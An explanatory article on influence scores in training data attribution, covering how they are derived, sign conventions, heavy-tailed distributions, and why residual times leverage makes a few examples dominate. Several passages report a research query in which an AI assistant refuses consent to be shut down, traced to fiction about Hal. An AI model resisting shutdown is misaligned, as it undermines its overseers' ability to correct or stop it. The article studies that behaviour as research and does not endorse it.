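# Heavy-tailed influence scores: why a few training examples score so high, and how many to inspect

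## What an influence score measures, and what "helpful" and "harmful" mean

An influence score estimates how much one training example changed what a machine-learning model does. In training data attribution, researchers use these scores to trace a model's behaviour back to its data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the task as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more or less weight. The scores help people find mislabelled data and give some idea of what a language model draws on for a particular answer.

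A large training set holds millions of examples or more, and each has a score for every behaviour. These scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest, so researchers tend to sort the examples by score and read only those ranked most helpful and most harmful. Whether this is sound depends on what the score measures, and the labels "helpful" and "harmful" are easy to misread.

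### The missing example

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example has a loss, a number that is small when the model's output fits the example and large when it doesn't. For a language model, the loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the passage's words. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, using the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient lowers the loss.

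The query is the behaviour whose origins someone wants to trace, such as the label a classifier gives to one picture. For language models, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a prompt and a completion as the query, and measured the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. In one query, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down, and in the completion the assistant refuses.

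An example's leave-one-out effect is the change in the query's measurement when the model is retrained without that example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by asking how the model's predictions would change if it had never had a given training point. The effect depends on the training run as well as the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the data and even the random seed can change it, sometimes by a lot.

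Measuring the effect directly takes one extra training run per example. This isn't feasible for a model that cost millions of dollars to train once, so nearly all influence scores estimate the effect without a separate run for each example.

### From deleted data points to a formula

Statisticians studied a small version of the problem in the 1970s. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the derivative of a statistical estimate with respect to the data, which is how fast the estimate changes when the data change slightly. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, started from deleting one data point, refitting the regression, and measuring how far the coefficients move. Cook showed that linear regression doesn't need the refitting, because the exact effect of each deletion can be calculated from the single full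 fit, using the point's residual (how far the regression misses it) and how unusual its inputs are. In one of Cook's examples, employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its expected spread, but removing it would hardly have changed the coefficients. The most influential year was 1951.

Neural networks have no such exact shortcut. Koh and Liang brought the derivative version to them in 2017, under its statistical name, the influence function. The derivation is short. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At a minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and the minimum moves by some small amount $\Delta$. At the new minimum the gradients must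 again cancel, which to a first approximation requires

$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, or curvature matrix: a table with a row and a column for every parameter, recording how quickly the slopes of the average loss change as the parameters move. If $f$ is the quantity that the query measures, its change is $\nabla f$ times $\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence score:

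$$s(z) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \bigl(-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\bigr).$$

The rightmost factor is the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters, and the push is tiny if the model already fits $z$ almost perfectly. The query gradient on the left is the direction of parameter change that would strengthen the queried behaviour. The inverse curvature matrix between them adjusts the push for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. This resistance is strong in directions where the average loss curves steeply and weak where it is nearly flat, so a single example can move the parameters a long way in the flat directions.

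Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that $f$ will change by $-s(z)/n$. Adding a second copy of $z$ should change $f$ by the same amount in the opposite direction.

A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation. Fitting one number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares, with half the squared error as the loss, gives the mean, 4. The query is the fitted number itself. The curvature is 1, and the score of the data point 10 is 10 − 4 = 6. The formula predicts that deleting this point will lower the fit by 6/5, or 1.2. The actual drop is 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. With a thousand data points, the same calculation would be off by only 0.1%.

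Leaving out the curvature matrix can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Koh and Liang showed this with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the matrix, every training 7 counts as helpful for recognising a given test 7 and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative. When the matrix is included, many of the harmful images are 7s that the model treats as very different from the test image.

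The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual leave-one-out changes matched closely there. Neural networks usually don't meet them, because their loss has many minima and developers stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang still measured a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted changes and those found by retraining, for the 100 most influential points in a small convolutional network that had not converged.

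For large models, though, the usual repair also changes what the score means. Grosse and colleagues treat the score as an approximation to the proximal Bregman response function, which describes the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model to fit $z$ better or worse while keeping its parameters, and its outputs on the other data, close to where they were. This is a more local change than retraining, so the score may miss anything that would have gone differently early in training, among other possible errors.

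### Three ways to obtain a score

Retraining on subsets stays closest to the original question. The researcher trains many models on random parts of the data, rather than leaving out one example at a time, and then works out which examples made the difference. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the best-known version, called datamodels. A linear regression predicts each model's output on the query from which examples were in its training set, and the coefficient for an example is its score. The drawback is that reliable results need tens of thousands of training runs, according to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025).

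Gradient formulas with curvature need only one trained model, but they need $H^{-1}$. For a network with a billion parameters, $H$ would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Grosse and colleagues avoided building this matrix by using an approximation called EK-FAC, which let them study models of up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC ignores the curvature between layers. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the strength of the curvature along each resulting direction. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have two million entries in total, instead of a trillion. Grosse and colleagues also add a constant, the damping term, which guarantees that the inverse exists.

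They also save computation by combining the query gradient with the inverse curvature once, then taking a single product with each training gradient. Even so, scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining did, so they searched only a fraction of it, and the top-ranked examples are the highest-scoring only within that fraction.

Plain gradient similarity drops the curvature matrix, so an example scores high if its gradient points the same way as the query's. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a separate justification for this approach with a method called TracIn. Each time training uses an example, the loss on the query goes up or down a little, and TracIn credits the example with the total reduction. In practice, it takes the dot product of the two gradients at several saved checkpoints,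 weights each product by the step size, and adds them up. In the idealised version, where training uses one example at a time, the scores of all the examples sum exactly to the fall in the query's loss over training. TracIn therefore measures something different from the leave-one-out effect. If a training set holds two copies of a passage, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn credits both.

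The choice of method affects which training examples rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on fine-tuned language models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, gave the training data only moderately similar scores. Agreement between gradient methods and methods based on text similarity was low overall and varied with the task.

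### Which sign is which

Two researchers can compute the same influence and report it with opposite signs. Koh and Liang's formula gives the rate at which the query's loss changes as an example gains weight. A positive value means the loss goes up, so the example is harmful, but Koh and Liang flip the sign when they plot helpful images. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, keep the original sign and look for mislabelled data among the high positive scores. Work on language models more often bases scores on probability, which goes up when loss goes down. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores to examples whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, estimate how removing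 an example changes the query's loss, and note that this reverses the sign in Koh and Liang's formula.

| Work | What the score tracks | Positive means |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Query loss as the example gains weight | Harmful |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Query loss as the example gains weight | Harmful |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | Query loss when the example is absent | Helpful |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Reduction in query loss during training | Helpful |
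| Grosse and colleagues | Log-probability of the completion as the example gains weight | Helpful |

From here on, examples with positive scores strengthen the queried behaviour and are called helpful, while those with negative scores weaken it and are called harmful. Results from works that use the opposite convention appear with their signs reversed. "Most influential" is still ambiguous because, as Schoenegger and Roth note, it can refer to the largest scores regardless of sign, which mixes helpful and harmful examples.

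A training example is "helpful" if it makes the query's completion or label more likely, even if that completion or label is bad. When the query is the completion in which the assistant refuses to be shut down, the top-ranked passage for Grosse and colleagues' largest model is a piece of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. The passage is helpful because it makes the refusal more likely. Somebody worried about that refusal would look for its cause among the most helpful examples and for text that works against it among the most harmful ones. Pruthi and colleagues preferred the words "proponents" and "opponents" for a similar reason, because "helpful" reads oddly when the query's label is a mistake.

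Koh and Liang's hospital example shows how much influence scores depend on the choice of query. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving three who had returned and one who had not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. They picked one of those test children at random and used the correct answer for that child as the query. The four training children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned was strongly helpful, and the three who had were strongly harmful.

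Those three records were accurate. They were harmful because, in a sample that had lost most of its healthy children, they pulled the model away from the right answer. If the query had been the wrong answer that the model gave, every score would change sign and the ranking would reverse, because with only two possible outcomes, whatever raises the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. The three returners would then be at the helpful end of the ranking.

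### One query, many queries, or the example itself

Each of these scores is for a single query. Researchers are often interested in something broader, such as a model's errors in general, so they add up or average an example's scores over many queries. Jørgensen and colleagues do this over all the test images their model gets wrong. The formula is linear in the query gradient, so the sum equals the score for one combined query. But an example that strongly helps half of the queries and strongly harms the rest can have a combined score near zero, so an example with a weak effect in the same direction on every query can outrank it. The examples at the two ends of a summed ranking therefore need not be the ones that matter most for any one output.

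An example's self-influence is its influence score when it is also the query, so it measures how training on the example affects the model's fit to that same example. The same gradient then appears on both sides of the curvature matrix, and under the formula's assumptions the score can't be negative, so a self-influence ranking has no harmful examples. A high score means that the model would fit the example much worse without having trained on it. Mislabeled examples often score high because the rest of the data leads the model to predict a different label.

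Pruthi and colleagues tested this by giving wrong labels to 10% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ranking all the images by self-influence. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions computed on the network's last layer. The model had to learn the examples near the top of such a list individually, and they may have had very little effect on anything else it does.

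## How unevenly influence is spread across a training set

Koh and Liang deliberately thinned out the data in their hospital example, so the huge scores of its four children don't show how uneven scores are in an ordinary training set. Other researchers have measured this unevenness for a malware detector with over two million training files and for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They make different claims about the scores, describing them as skewed, heavy-tailed or following a power law.

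### Skew, heavy tails and power laws

A distribution is skewed if its values stretch much further on one side of the middle than on the other. It has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution, where the number of examples above a given score falls by the same factor with each further unit. If that factor is 2, about one example in a million scores above 20. An exponential distribution is skewed, because its scores start at zero and stretch only upwards, but its tail isn't heavy. Influence scores for one query can be positive or negative, so they could have a heavy tail at each end and no skew.

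A power law is one kind of heavy tail. The chance that a score exceeds $x$ falls as $x^{-a}$, where $a$ is the tail index. A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail. Doubling $x$ divides the chance by $2^a$, no matter how large $x$ is. If every score is at least 1 and $a$ is 2, one example in 400 has a score above 20.

Many quantities that vary widely do not follow a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of the abundance of North American bird species, which spans more than five orders of magnitude but probably follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the abundances form a bell curve.

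Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) write in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Usually the law holds only above some minimum value. They also warn against the common way of identifying a power law, which is to plot the data on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line. When they generated 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5 and fitted lines to the histograms, they got estimates of the exponent between 1.2 and 1.5. Even with an accurate estimate, it takes a separate comparison to show that a power law describes the data better than a log-normal or another alternative.

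The exponent that Clauset and colleagues use describes the density, the relative frequency of scores close to $x$, whereas the tail index describes the chance of exceeding $x$. The density falls faster by one power of $x$, so a density exponent of 2.5 means a tail index of 1.5. Papers on influence scores don't always make clear which of the two they report.

The top share is the part of the total that the highest-ranked fraction of examples holds. For a pure power law it depends only on the tail index. Suppose that every score is at least $m$, and that a fraction $p = (x/m)^{-a}$ of the examples score above $x$. Those examples hold a fraction $(x/m)^{1-a}$ of the total, and eliminating $x/m$ gives

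$$\text{top share} = p^{\,1-1/a}.$$

The formula needs $a$ to be above 1, because otherwise the average score is infinite.

| Tail index $a$ | Top 0.1% holds | Top 1% holds | Top 10% holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 32% | 46% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 22% |

The first row roughly matches the distribution of wealth in the United States, based on the exponent in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. A top share alone doesn't show that a tail is heavy, because the top 1% of an exponential distribution holds 5.6% of the total, slightly more than the top 1% of a pure power law with $a = 3$.

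### A malware detector with two million training files

Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, scored the training data of a malware detector at the security company Cylance. The detector was a logistic regression that classified files as clean or malicious, trained on 2,342,274 Windows program files with 98,450 features each. An automatic system had labeled the files by looking for known malware signatures. It missed many malicious programs, especially new ones, so some of the "clean" labels were wrong.

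Their score is a version of Cook's distance, a 1977 measure of how far deleting a file moves the model's weights. It is roughly the model's squared error on the file multiplied by a measure of how unusual the file's features are. To make the calculation feasible, they compressed the features into 5,000 random combinations. Scoring every file then took about an hour and a half, and a second run with different random combinations gave almost identical scores (correlation 0.9995).

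The top 0.1% of files, about 2,300 of them, held 6.3% of the total influence, which is 63 times their proportional share. But Cook's distance is a squared quantity, which widens the gaps between files, so a file that moves the weights ten times as far gets a hundred times the score. If the scores followed a pure power law, a share of 6.3% would imply a tail index of about 1.7. The unsquared movements would then have an index of about 3.3, and the top 0.1% would hold only about 0.8% of the total movement.

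To test whether high-scoring files really had more influence, Wojnowicz and colleagues deleted files and retrained the model. With all the files, a version of the detector that penalises large weights classified 99.47% of the test files correctly. Deleting about 10% of the training files at random left the accuracy at 99.45%, whereas deleting the same number of top-scoring files cut it to 90.24%. Wrong labels may explain some of this drop, because the same automatic system labelled both the training and test files. If the deleted files had wrong labels, the retrained model could classify similar test files correctly and still be marked wrong. Wojnowicz and colleagues note this possibility but don't believe that all the influential files had wrong labels.

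They also measured how far the weights moved, adding up the absolute changes:

| Files deleted | Movement after deleting random files | Movement after deleting top-scoring files |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 4,486 | 4,646 |
| 23,000 | 4,979 | 30,504 |
| 230,000 | 17,049 | 79,026 |

Deleting the 23,000 top-scoring files moved the weights six times as far as deleting 23,000 random ones. With 23 files, the difference was under 4%. Deleting 23 random files also moved the weights nearly as far as deleting 23,000 random files, so most of the movement in the 23-file case probably comes from refitting the model, not from the missing files. The top 23 may well have had unusually large effects, but this measurement couldn't detect them. The evidence that the ranking is useful covers its top 1% or 10%, which is far more files than the couple of dozen a person might read.

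Wojnowicz and colleagues examined by hand the ten most influential files among those where the model disagreed with the label. All ten were labeled "clean", but the model classified them as "malicious". Eight turned out to be malicious or at least suspicious, including a program for sending fraudulent text messages, a bulk mailer that used a network of hijacked computers, and a video editor carrying a worm that four commercial scanners had missed. The other two, an encryption installer and a printer driver, were legitimate.

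These ten files were already suspect because the model's predictions disagreed with their labels, and they weren't the ten most influential overall. Even within the most influential 1% of files, the model's prediction matched the label 99.41% of the time. The score helped shorten the list of suspect files. The model classified 1,780 files labeled "clean" as malicious, and only 133 of them were in the most influential 1%. There was also some evidence that high scores go with doubtful labels in general. Among "clean" files whose publishers had reputation ratings, about 31% of ordinary files came from highly trusted publishers, compared with about 5% of the most influential 0.1%.

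### Positive and negative scores cancel

Cook's distances can't be negative, so adding them up gives a sensible total. Scores for a single query have signs, and over a whole training set they add up to nothing. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Each score multiplies one of these gradients by the same query gradient and the same inverse curvature matrix, so

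$$\sum_i s(z_i) = \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\Bigl(-\sum_i \nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)\Bigr) = 0.$$

In regression, this cancellation is what statisticians call the normal equations: the residuals, weighted by any one of the input features, sum to zero.

In the earlier example of fitting one number to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the scores are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, which sum to zero. A percentage of a zero total is meaningless, so researchers compute shares separately for the helpful and the harmful examples. The shares can differ a lot between the two sides. Here the data point 10 accounts for all of the positive influence, while the most negative score, −3, accounts for only half of the negative influence. Because the two sides have the same total size, many small scores at one end of a ranking can balance a few very large ones at the other.

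The cancellation depends on the model being at an unregularised minimum. If training includes a penalty on large weights, the examples' gradients balance the penalty's gradient rather than cancelling out. The damping term that Grosse and colleagues add to the curvature doesn't affect the cancellation, because it only changes the matrix that multiplies the zero sum. Stopping training before the minimum can affect it. *ZOIF* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, saves computation by applying the influence formula to a pretrained model without first bringing it to a minimum. The scores then needn't sum to zero, so either the positive or the negative scores can outweigh the others.

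*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring, scored fine-tuning examples by multiplying gradients and averaging the results over a validation set. Most of the scores were positive. They could still sum to zero if the negative scores were larger in magnitude, but the positive majority could equally mean that the model was still some way from a minimum.

Scores from methods that follow the course of training, such as TracIn, needn't add up to zero. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score an example by how far its update moves the model towards its final parameters. Over a whole run, these scores add up to the squared distance between the first and last parameters, which is positive by construction. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 0–1% of sampled examples had negative scores for most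 of the first half of training, but this rose to around 8–10% near the end. How many examples count as harmful, and so how concentrated the harm is, depends partly on how influence is defined.

### The tail in large language models

To measure how concentrated influence is, Grosse and colleagues scored over 5 million training sequences for their 52-billion-parameter model. Each sequence was 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For each query, they fitted curves to the top 500 scores, which is the top 0.01%. A power law fitted best for most queries, ahead of six alternatives that included the exponential and the Weibull, or stretched exponential, and a goodness-of-fit test didn't reject it. This is decent evidence for a heavy tail but weaker evidence for a power law in particular. The alternatives didn't include the log-normal, which Clauset and colleagues treat as one of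 the main rivals, and a test on 500 scores may miss a moderate misfit.

In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. This calculation excludes negative scores.

Grosse and colleagues report exponents of 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three of the queries, including the one in which the assistant refuses to be shut down. Their formula for the cumulative distribution treats the exponent as the tail index $a$. But they also write that the standard deviation is infinite for these three queries, which for a power law requires $a$ to be 2 or less. The reported numbers meet this condition only if they are density exponents, which equal $a + 1$. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the rule they use for infinite moments, and does so for the density exponent. The printed formula therefore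 probably contains an error, and the tail indices are about 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57.

The measured shares also suggest that the reported exponents are not tail indices. Under a pure power law, shares of 12% and 52% for the top 1% correspond to tail indices of about 1.9 and 1.2. If the reported exponents were tail indices, the top 1% would hold only 6–9% for these queries, less than in any query that Grosse and colleagues measured.

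This check is loose because the shares and the exponents come from different models and different parts of the ranking. For most of the remaining queries, the standard deviation is finite but the third or fourth moment is infinite, so the tail index is between 2 and 4. A pure power law with an index in that range would give the top 1% a share of at most 10%, but the lowest measured share was 12%. This is probably because most ordinary sequences have scores very close to zero, so the top 1% as a whole scores far above them even where the extreme tail is less heavy.

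With a tail index this low, the top of the list also depends on how much data was scanned. In a pure power law, the typical largest score among $n$ examples grows as $n^{1/a}$. Scanning ten times as many sequences would raise it about sixfold for the shutdown query, whose tail index is 1.28, and about twofold if the index were 3. Grosse and colleagues think their partial search likely missed sequences with more influence than any they show.

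Grosse and colleagues also call their top shares "very crude", because adding up only the positive scores can hide cancellation. Suppose a million sequences have scores of +0.001 or −0.001 at random, while another 100 have scores of +1 and 100 more have scores of −1 to balance them. The positive scores total about 600, and the 100 strong positive sequences hold a sixth of that. But the million weak sequences largely cancel, leaving a net influence on the query of only about 1 in either direction, while the 100 strong positive ones have a combined influence of 100. Influence is therefore far more concentrated when measured by net effect than when measured by share of the positive total. They suspect that their figures understate the concentration for this reason, and they know of no good way to correct them.

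### Factual and reasoning queries

A model might be expected to rely on a few documents when it looks up a fact and on many when it works through a calculation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) could test this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, because they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical queries for each of two models. Both models came from the company Cohere, and they had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

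For each query, they took the top 500 documents and plotted the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the rank. A power law gives a straight line on this plot. Its slope is $-1/a$, so a steeper line means a heavier tail. The table gives their average slopes, with the tail index that each one implies in brackets:

| Model and answers | Reasoning queries | Factual queries |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, correct | −0.36 (2.8) | −0.34 (2.9) |
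| 7 billion parameters, incorrect | −0.33 (3.0) | −0.34 (2.9) |
| 35 billion parameters, correct | −0.36 (2.8) | −0.32 (3.1) |
| 35 billion parameters, incorrect | −0.38 (2.6) | −0.34 (2.9) |

The slopes are almost the same for both kinds of query. They differ noticeably only in the larger model, where the reasoning queries have steeper lines, the opposite of what one might expect. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. But the gap of 0.04 is about as large as the spread within each group, and noise may also contribute to it. The query with the steepest line, at −0.45, asks for the slope of a line through two points, and its top-ranked document is a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946.

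These tails are lighter than those of Grosse and colleagues' three heaviest-tailed queries and similar to the rest. With a slope of −0.36, the top document scores about nine times as high as the 500th. Ruis and colleagues report that the top 5% of documents accounted for about 20% of the positive influence, and that the negative side of the ranking looked similar. Fitting a line to ranks is less risky than fitting one to a histogram, but it still can't show that the curve is a power law. In Clauset and colleagues' simulation with a true exponent of 2.5, the rank method gave estimates of 2.49 and 2.57.

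### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent figures for how concentrated influence is. Its method trains small add-on components to imitate the effect of training on different subsets of the data, then solves for the scores of individual examples. In a small language model fine-tuned on three sets of instructions, the top 10% of examples accounted for 80% to 90% of the total influence, measured by absolute value. In pretraining, only about 55 of more than a million examples had any influence on a typical query.

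But the method assumes much of this concentration. It has far fewer measurements than examples, so it favours solutions with few non-zero scores by penalising the scores' total size, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The pretraining scores also predicted retrained models' behaviour poorly, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.16. Dagli and colleagues report a much lower top share, 18%, for a fourth fine-tuning set, which concerns safety. That figure conflicts with their report that 68% of this set's scores were zero, because the top 10% of all examples would then hold at least 31% of the total even if every non-zero score were equal.

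Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used the same kind of influence function as Grosse and colleagues on a set of worked mathematical solutions. They compared a model before and after fine-tuning on the solutions, and separated the test questions it had learned to answer from those it now got wrong. The histograms for both groups had long tails. For the wrong answers, a few outlier solutions did most to push the model towards the error. (In the terms used here, those solutions are helpful examples for a query that consists of the wrong answer.) Humane and colleagues give no top shares, but they averaged each example's rank as well as its score across questions, so that a few questions with huge scores wouldn't decide which examples to remove.

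In linear regression, researchers can calculate how large the biggest influence should be by chance. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derived the distribution of the largest influence that any group of data points has. For groups of a fixed size, the tail of this distribution is heavy if the data have heavy tails and light if they have light ones. A regression on light-tailed data therefore shouldn't have extreme outliers in influence, and a researcher who finds some can test whether they exceed what random sampling would produce. None of the works discussed here provides a comparable test for rankings of a large language model's training data.

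### A large share can still be a small effect

A top share measures influence relative to other training examples, so it doesn't show how much any example changed the model. Grosse and colleagues scale their scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of the sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1 nat, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to a probability increase of more than about 10%, were rare. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1.

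The completions contained much more than 1 nat of information, so a reader with no idea of what was coming would have found them very improbable. If a completion contains 50 nats and the effects of different sequences add up, it would take 500 sequences scoring 0.1 each to account for all of it, and scores that high were rare. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these outputs from many sequences together. The top 1% of sequences had 12 to 52 times their proportional share of the influence, but no single sequence was close to being the source of the output. In a scan of 5 million sequences, that top 1% is 50,000 sequences. If a pure power law held all the way up, the top 500 would hold between 1.4% and 27% of the positive influence.

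Ruis and colleagues found the same distinction between share and size. In their larger model, rankings were slightly more concentrated for reasoning queries than for factual ones, but the top documents for reasoning queries usually had less influence per nat of text the model produced. So the model usually depended less on particular documents in absolute terms when it reasoned, although the shares alone would suggest the opposite.

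A single training sequence can have a larger effect on a smaller model. For four queries on very different subjects, Grosse and colleagues show one influential passage for their smallest model, which has 810 million parameters, and one for their largest. The smallest model's passage scored higher every time, by a factor of between 2 and 27. The gap was largest for a completion that jokingly names Justin Bieber prime minister of Canada and Nickelback the official government band. For the smallest model, a passage about Nickelback's Grammy nomination scored 2.57, enough to multiply the completion's probability by about 13. The largest model's passage, a political satire set in the Scottish islands, scored 0.096.

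## Why some examples score far higher than others

Influence scores are uneven for at least two reasons. A score is a product of several quantities, and products vary much more than their factors. Training sets also contain many examples that resemble almost nothing else in the data, and a model may depend on one or two of them to handle similar cases.

### Residual times leverage

Cook's exact formula for linear regression shows the multiplication directly. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of point $i$, $r_i$ for its residual, and $X$ for the table of all inputs, with one row per point. Compared with a fit that leaves the point out, including it changes the coefficients by

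$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ is the curvature of the summed loss. The point's leverage, $h_i$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual its inputs are. The effect is therefore the residual times the input, scaled by the inverse curvature and divided by one minus the leverage.

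For example, a line through the origin fitted to five points has only one coefficient, the slope. Here the slope is 0.609, and the curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, 46.

| $x$ | $y$ | Residual | Leverage | Exact effect on slope | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.591 | 0.022 | +0.013 | +0.013 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.191 | 0.022 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.883 | 0.087 | +0.042 | +0.038 |
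| 2 | 1.9 | 0.683 | 0.087 | +0.033 | +0.030 |
| 6 | 3.0 | −0.652 | 0.783 | −0.391 | −0.085 |

Without the last point, the slope would be exactly 1.0. That point accounts for about 81% of the total absolute influence, even though two other points have larger residuals. The residuals differ by a factor of at most 4.6 and the inputs by a factor of 6, but the largest effect is 92 times the smallest.

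The last point's residual is small only because the line has tilted towards it. A line fitted to the other four points would predict 6 at $x = 6$, which is 3 too high. Dividing the residual by one minus the leverage gives this error, −0.652/0.217 = −3.0. So the formula multiplies the input by the error the model would make on the point if it were fitted without that point.

The first-order formula behind influence functions leaves out this division, and gives −0.085 for the last point instead of −0.391. It treats the curvature as fixed, but the last point supplies 36 of the 46 units of curvature, so deleting it also removes most of the resistance to change. The point's share of the absolute influence drops from 81% to 50%. (It has to be 50%, because first-order scores sum to zero and this is the only negative one.)

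Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same error in logistic regressions that classified images, sounds and emails. They deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. Ordinary influence functions usually predicted too small a change, but dividing each example's score by one minus its leverage brought the predictions close to the actual changes. The correction mattered less when there were many more examples than parameters, or when training strongly penalised large weights. Where it does matter, ordinary scores understate the influence of the examples with the most leverage, so true influence may be more unevenly distributed than the scores are.

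Cook's distance squares the size of the shift in the coefficients, giving more weight to movement in directions that the data pin down firmly. Up to a constant, it equals

$$r_i^2\,\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

In the five-point example, the last point holds 98% of the total Cook's distance, compared with 81% of the total unsquared influence. Wojnowicz and colleagues print the formula for Cook's distance with $1-h_i$ unsquared, which doesn't follow from their deletion formula if $r_i$ is the ordinary residual. Their version would give the last point 92%. The difference is probably small for their malware detector, because the average leverage is only about 0.2% (5,000 compressed features divided by 2.3 million files).

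A point has high leverage when it lies far from the other points in a direction along which they hardly vary. For example, a file twice as large as average has little leverage if file sizes vary widely, but a file with a rare combination of features can have high leverage, because few other files help determine how the model treats that combination.

### What multiplication does to a tail

The product of two independent positive quantities has the heavier of their two tails. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states this precisely as Breiman's lemma. If one factor has a power-law tail with index $a$, and the other factor raised to some power above $a$ has a finite average, then the product also has tail index $a$.

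For example, suppose that the leverage part of a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-2}$, and that the error part is 1 or 3 with equal chance. For large $x$, the product exceeds $x$ with probability

$$\tfrac12 x^{-2} + \tfrac12 (x/3)^{-2} = 5x^{-2}.$$

The error part makes large products five times as common, but doubling $x$ still divides the probability of a product above $x$ by four. If both factors have power-law tails with the same index, the product has that index too, according to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011).

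Multiplying light-tailed quantities also produces heavier tails. The product of two independent quantities that follow bell curves has a roughly exponential tail, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve's. The product of three such quantities has a heavy tail, though it isn't a power law.

The lemma assumes that the factors are independent, but in real influence scores they are often related. Wojnowicz and colleagues suspect that automatic labelling makes more mistakes on unusual files. If so, those files would have both high leverage and large errors, and very large products would be more common than if leverage and error were independent.

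### The same factors in a neural network

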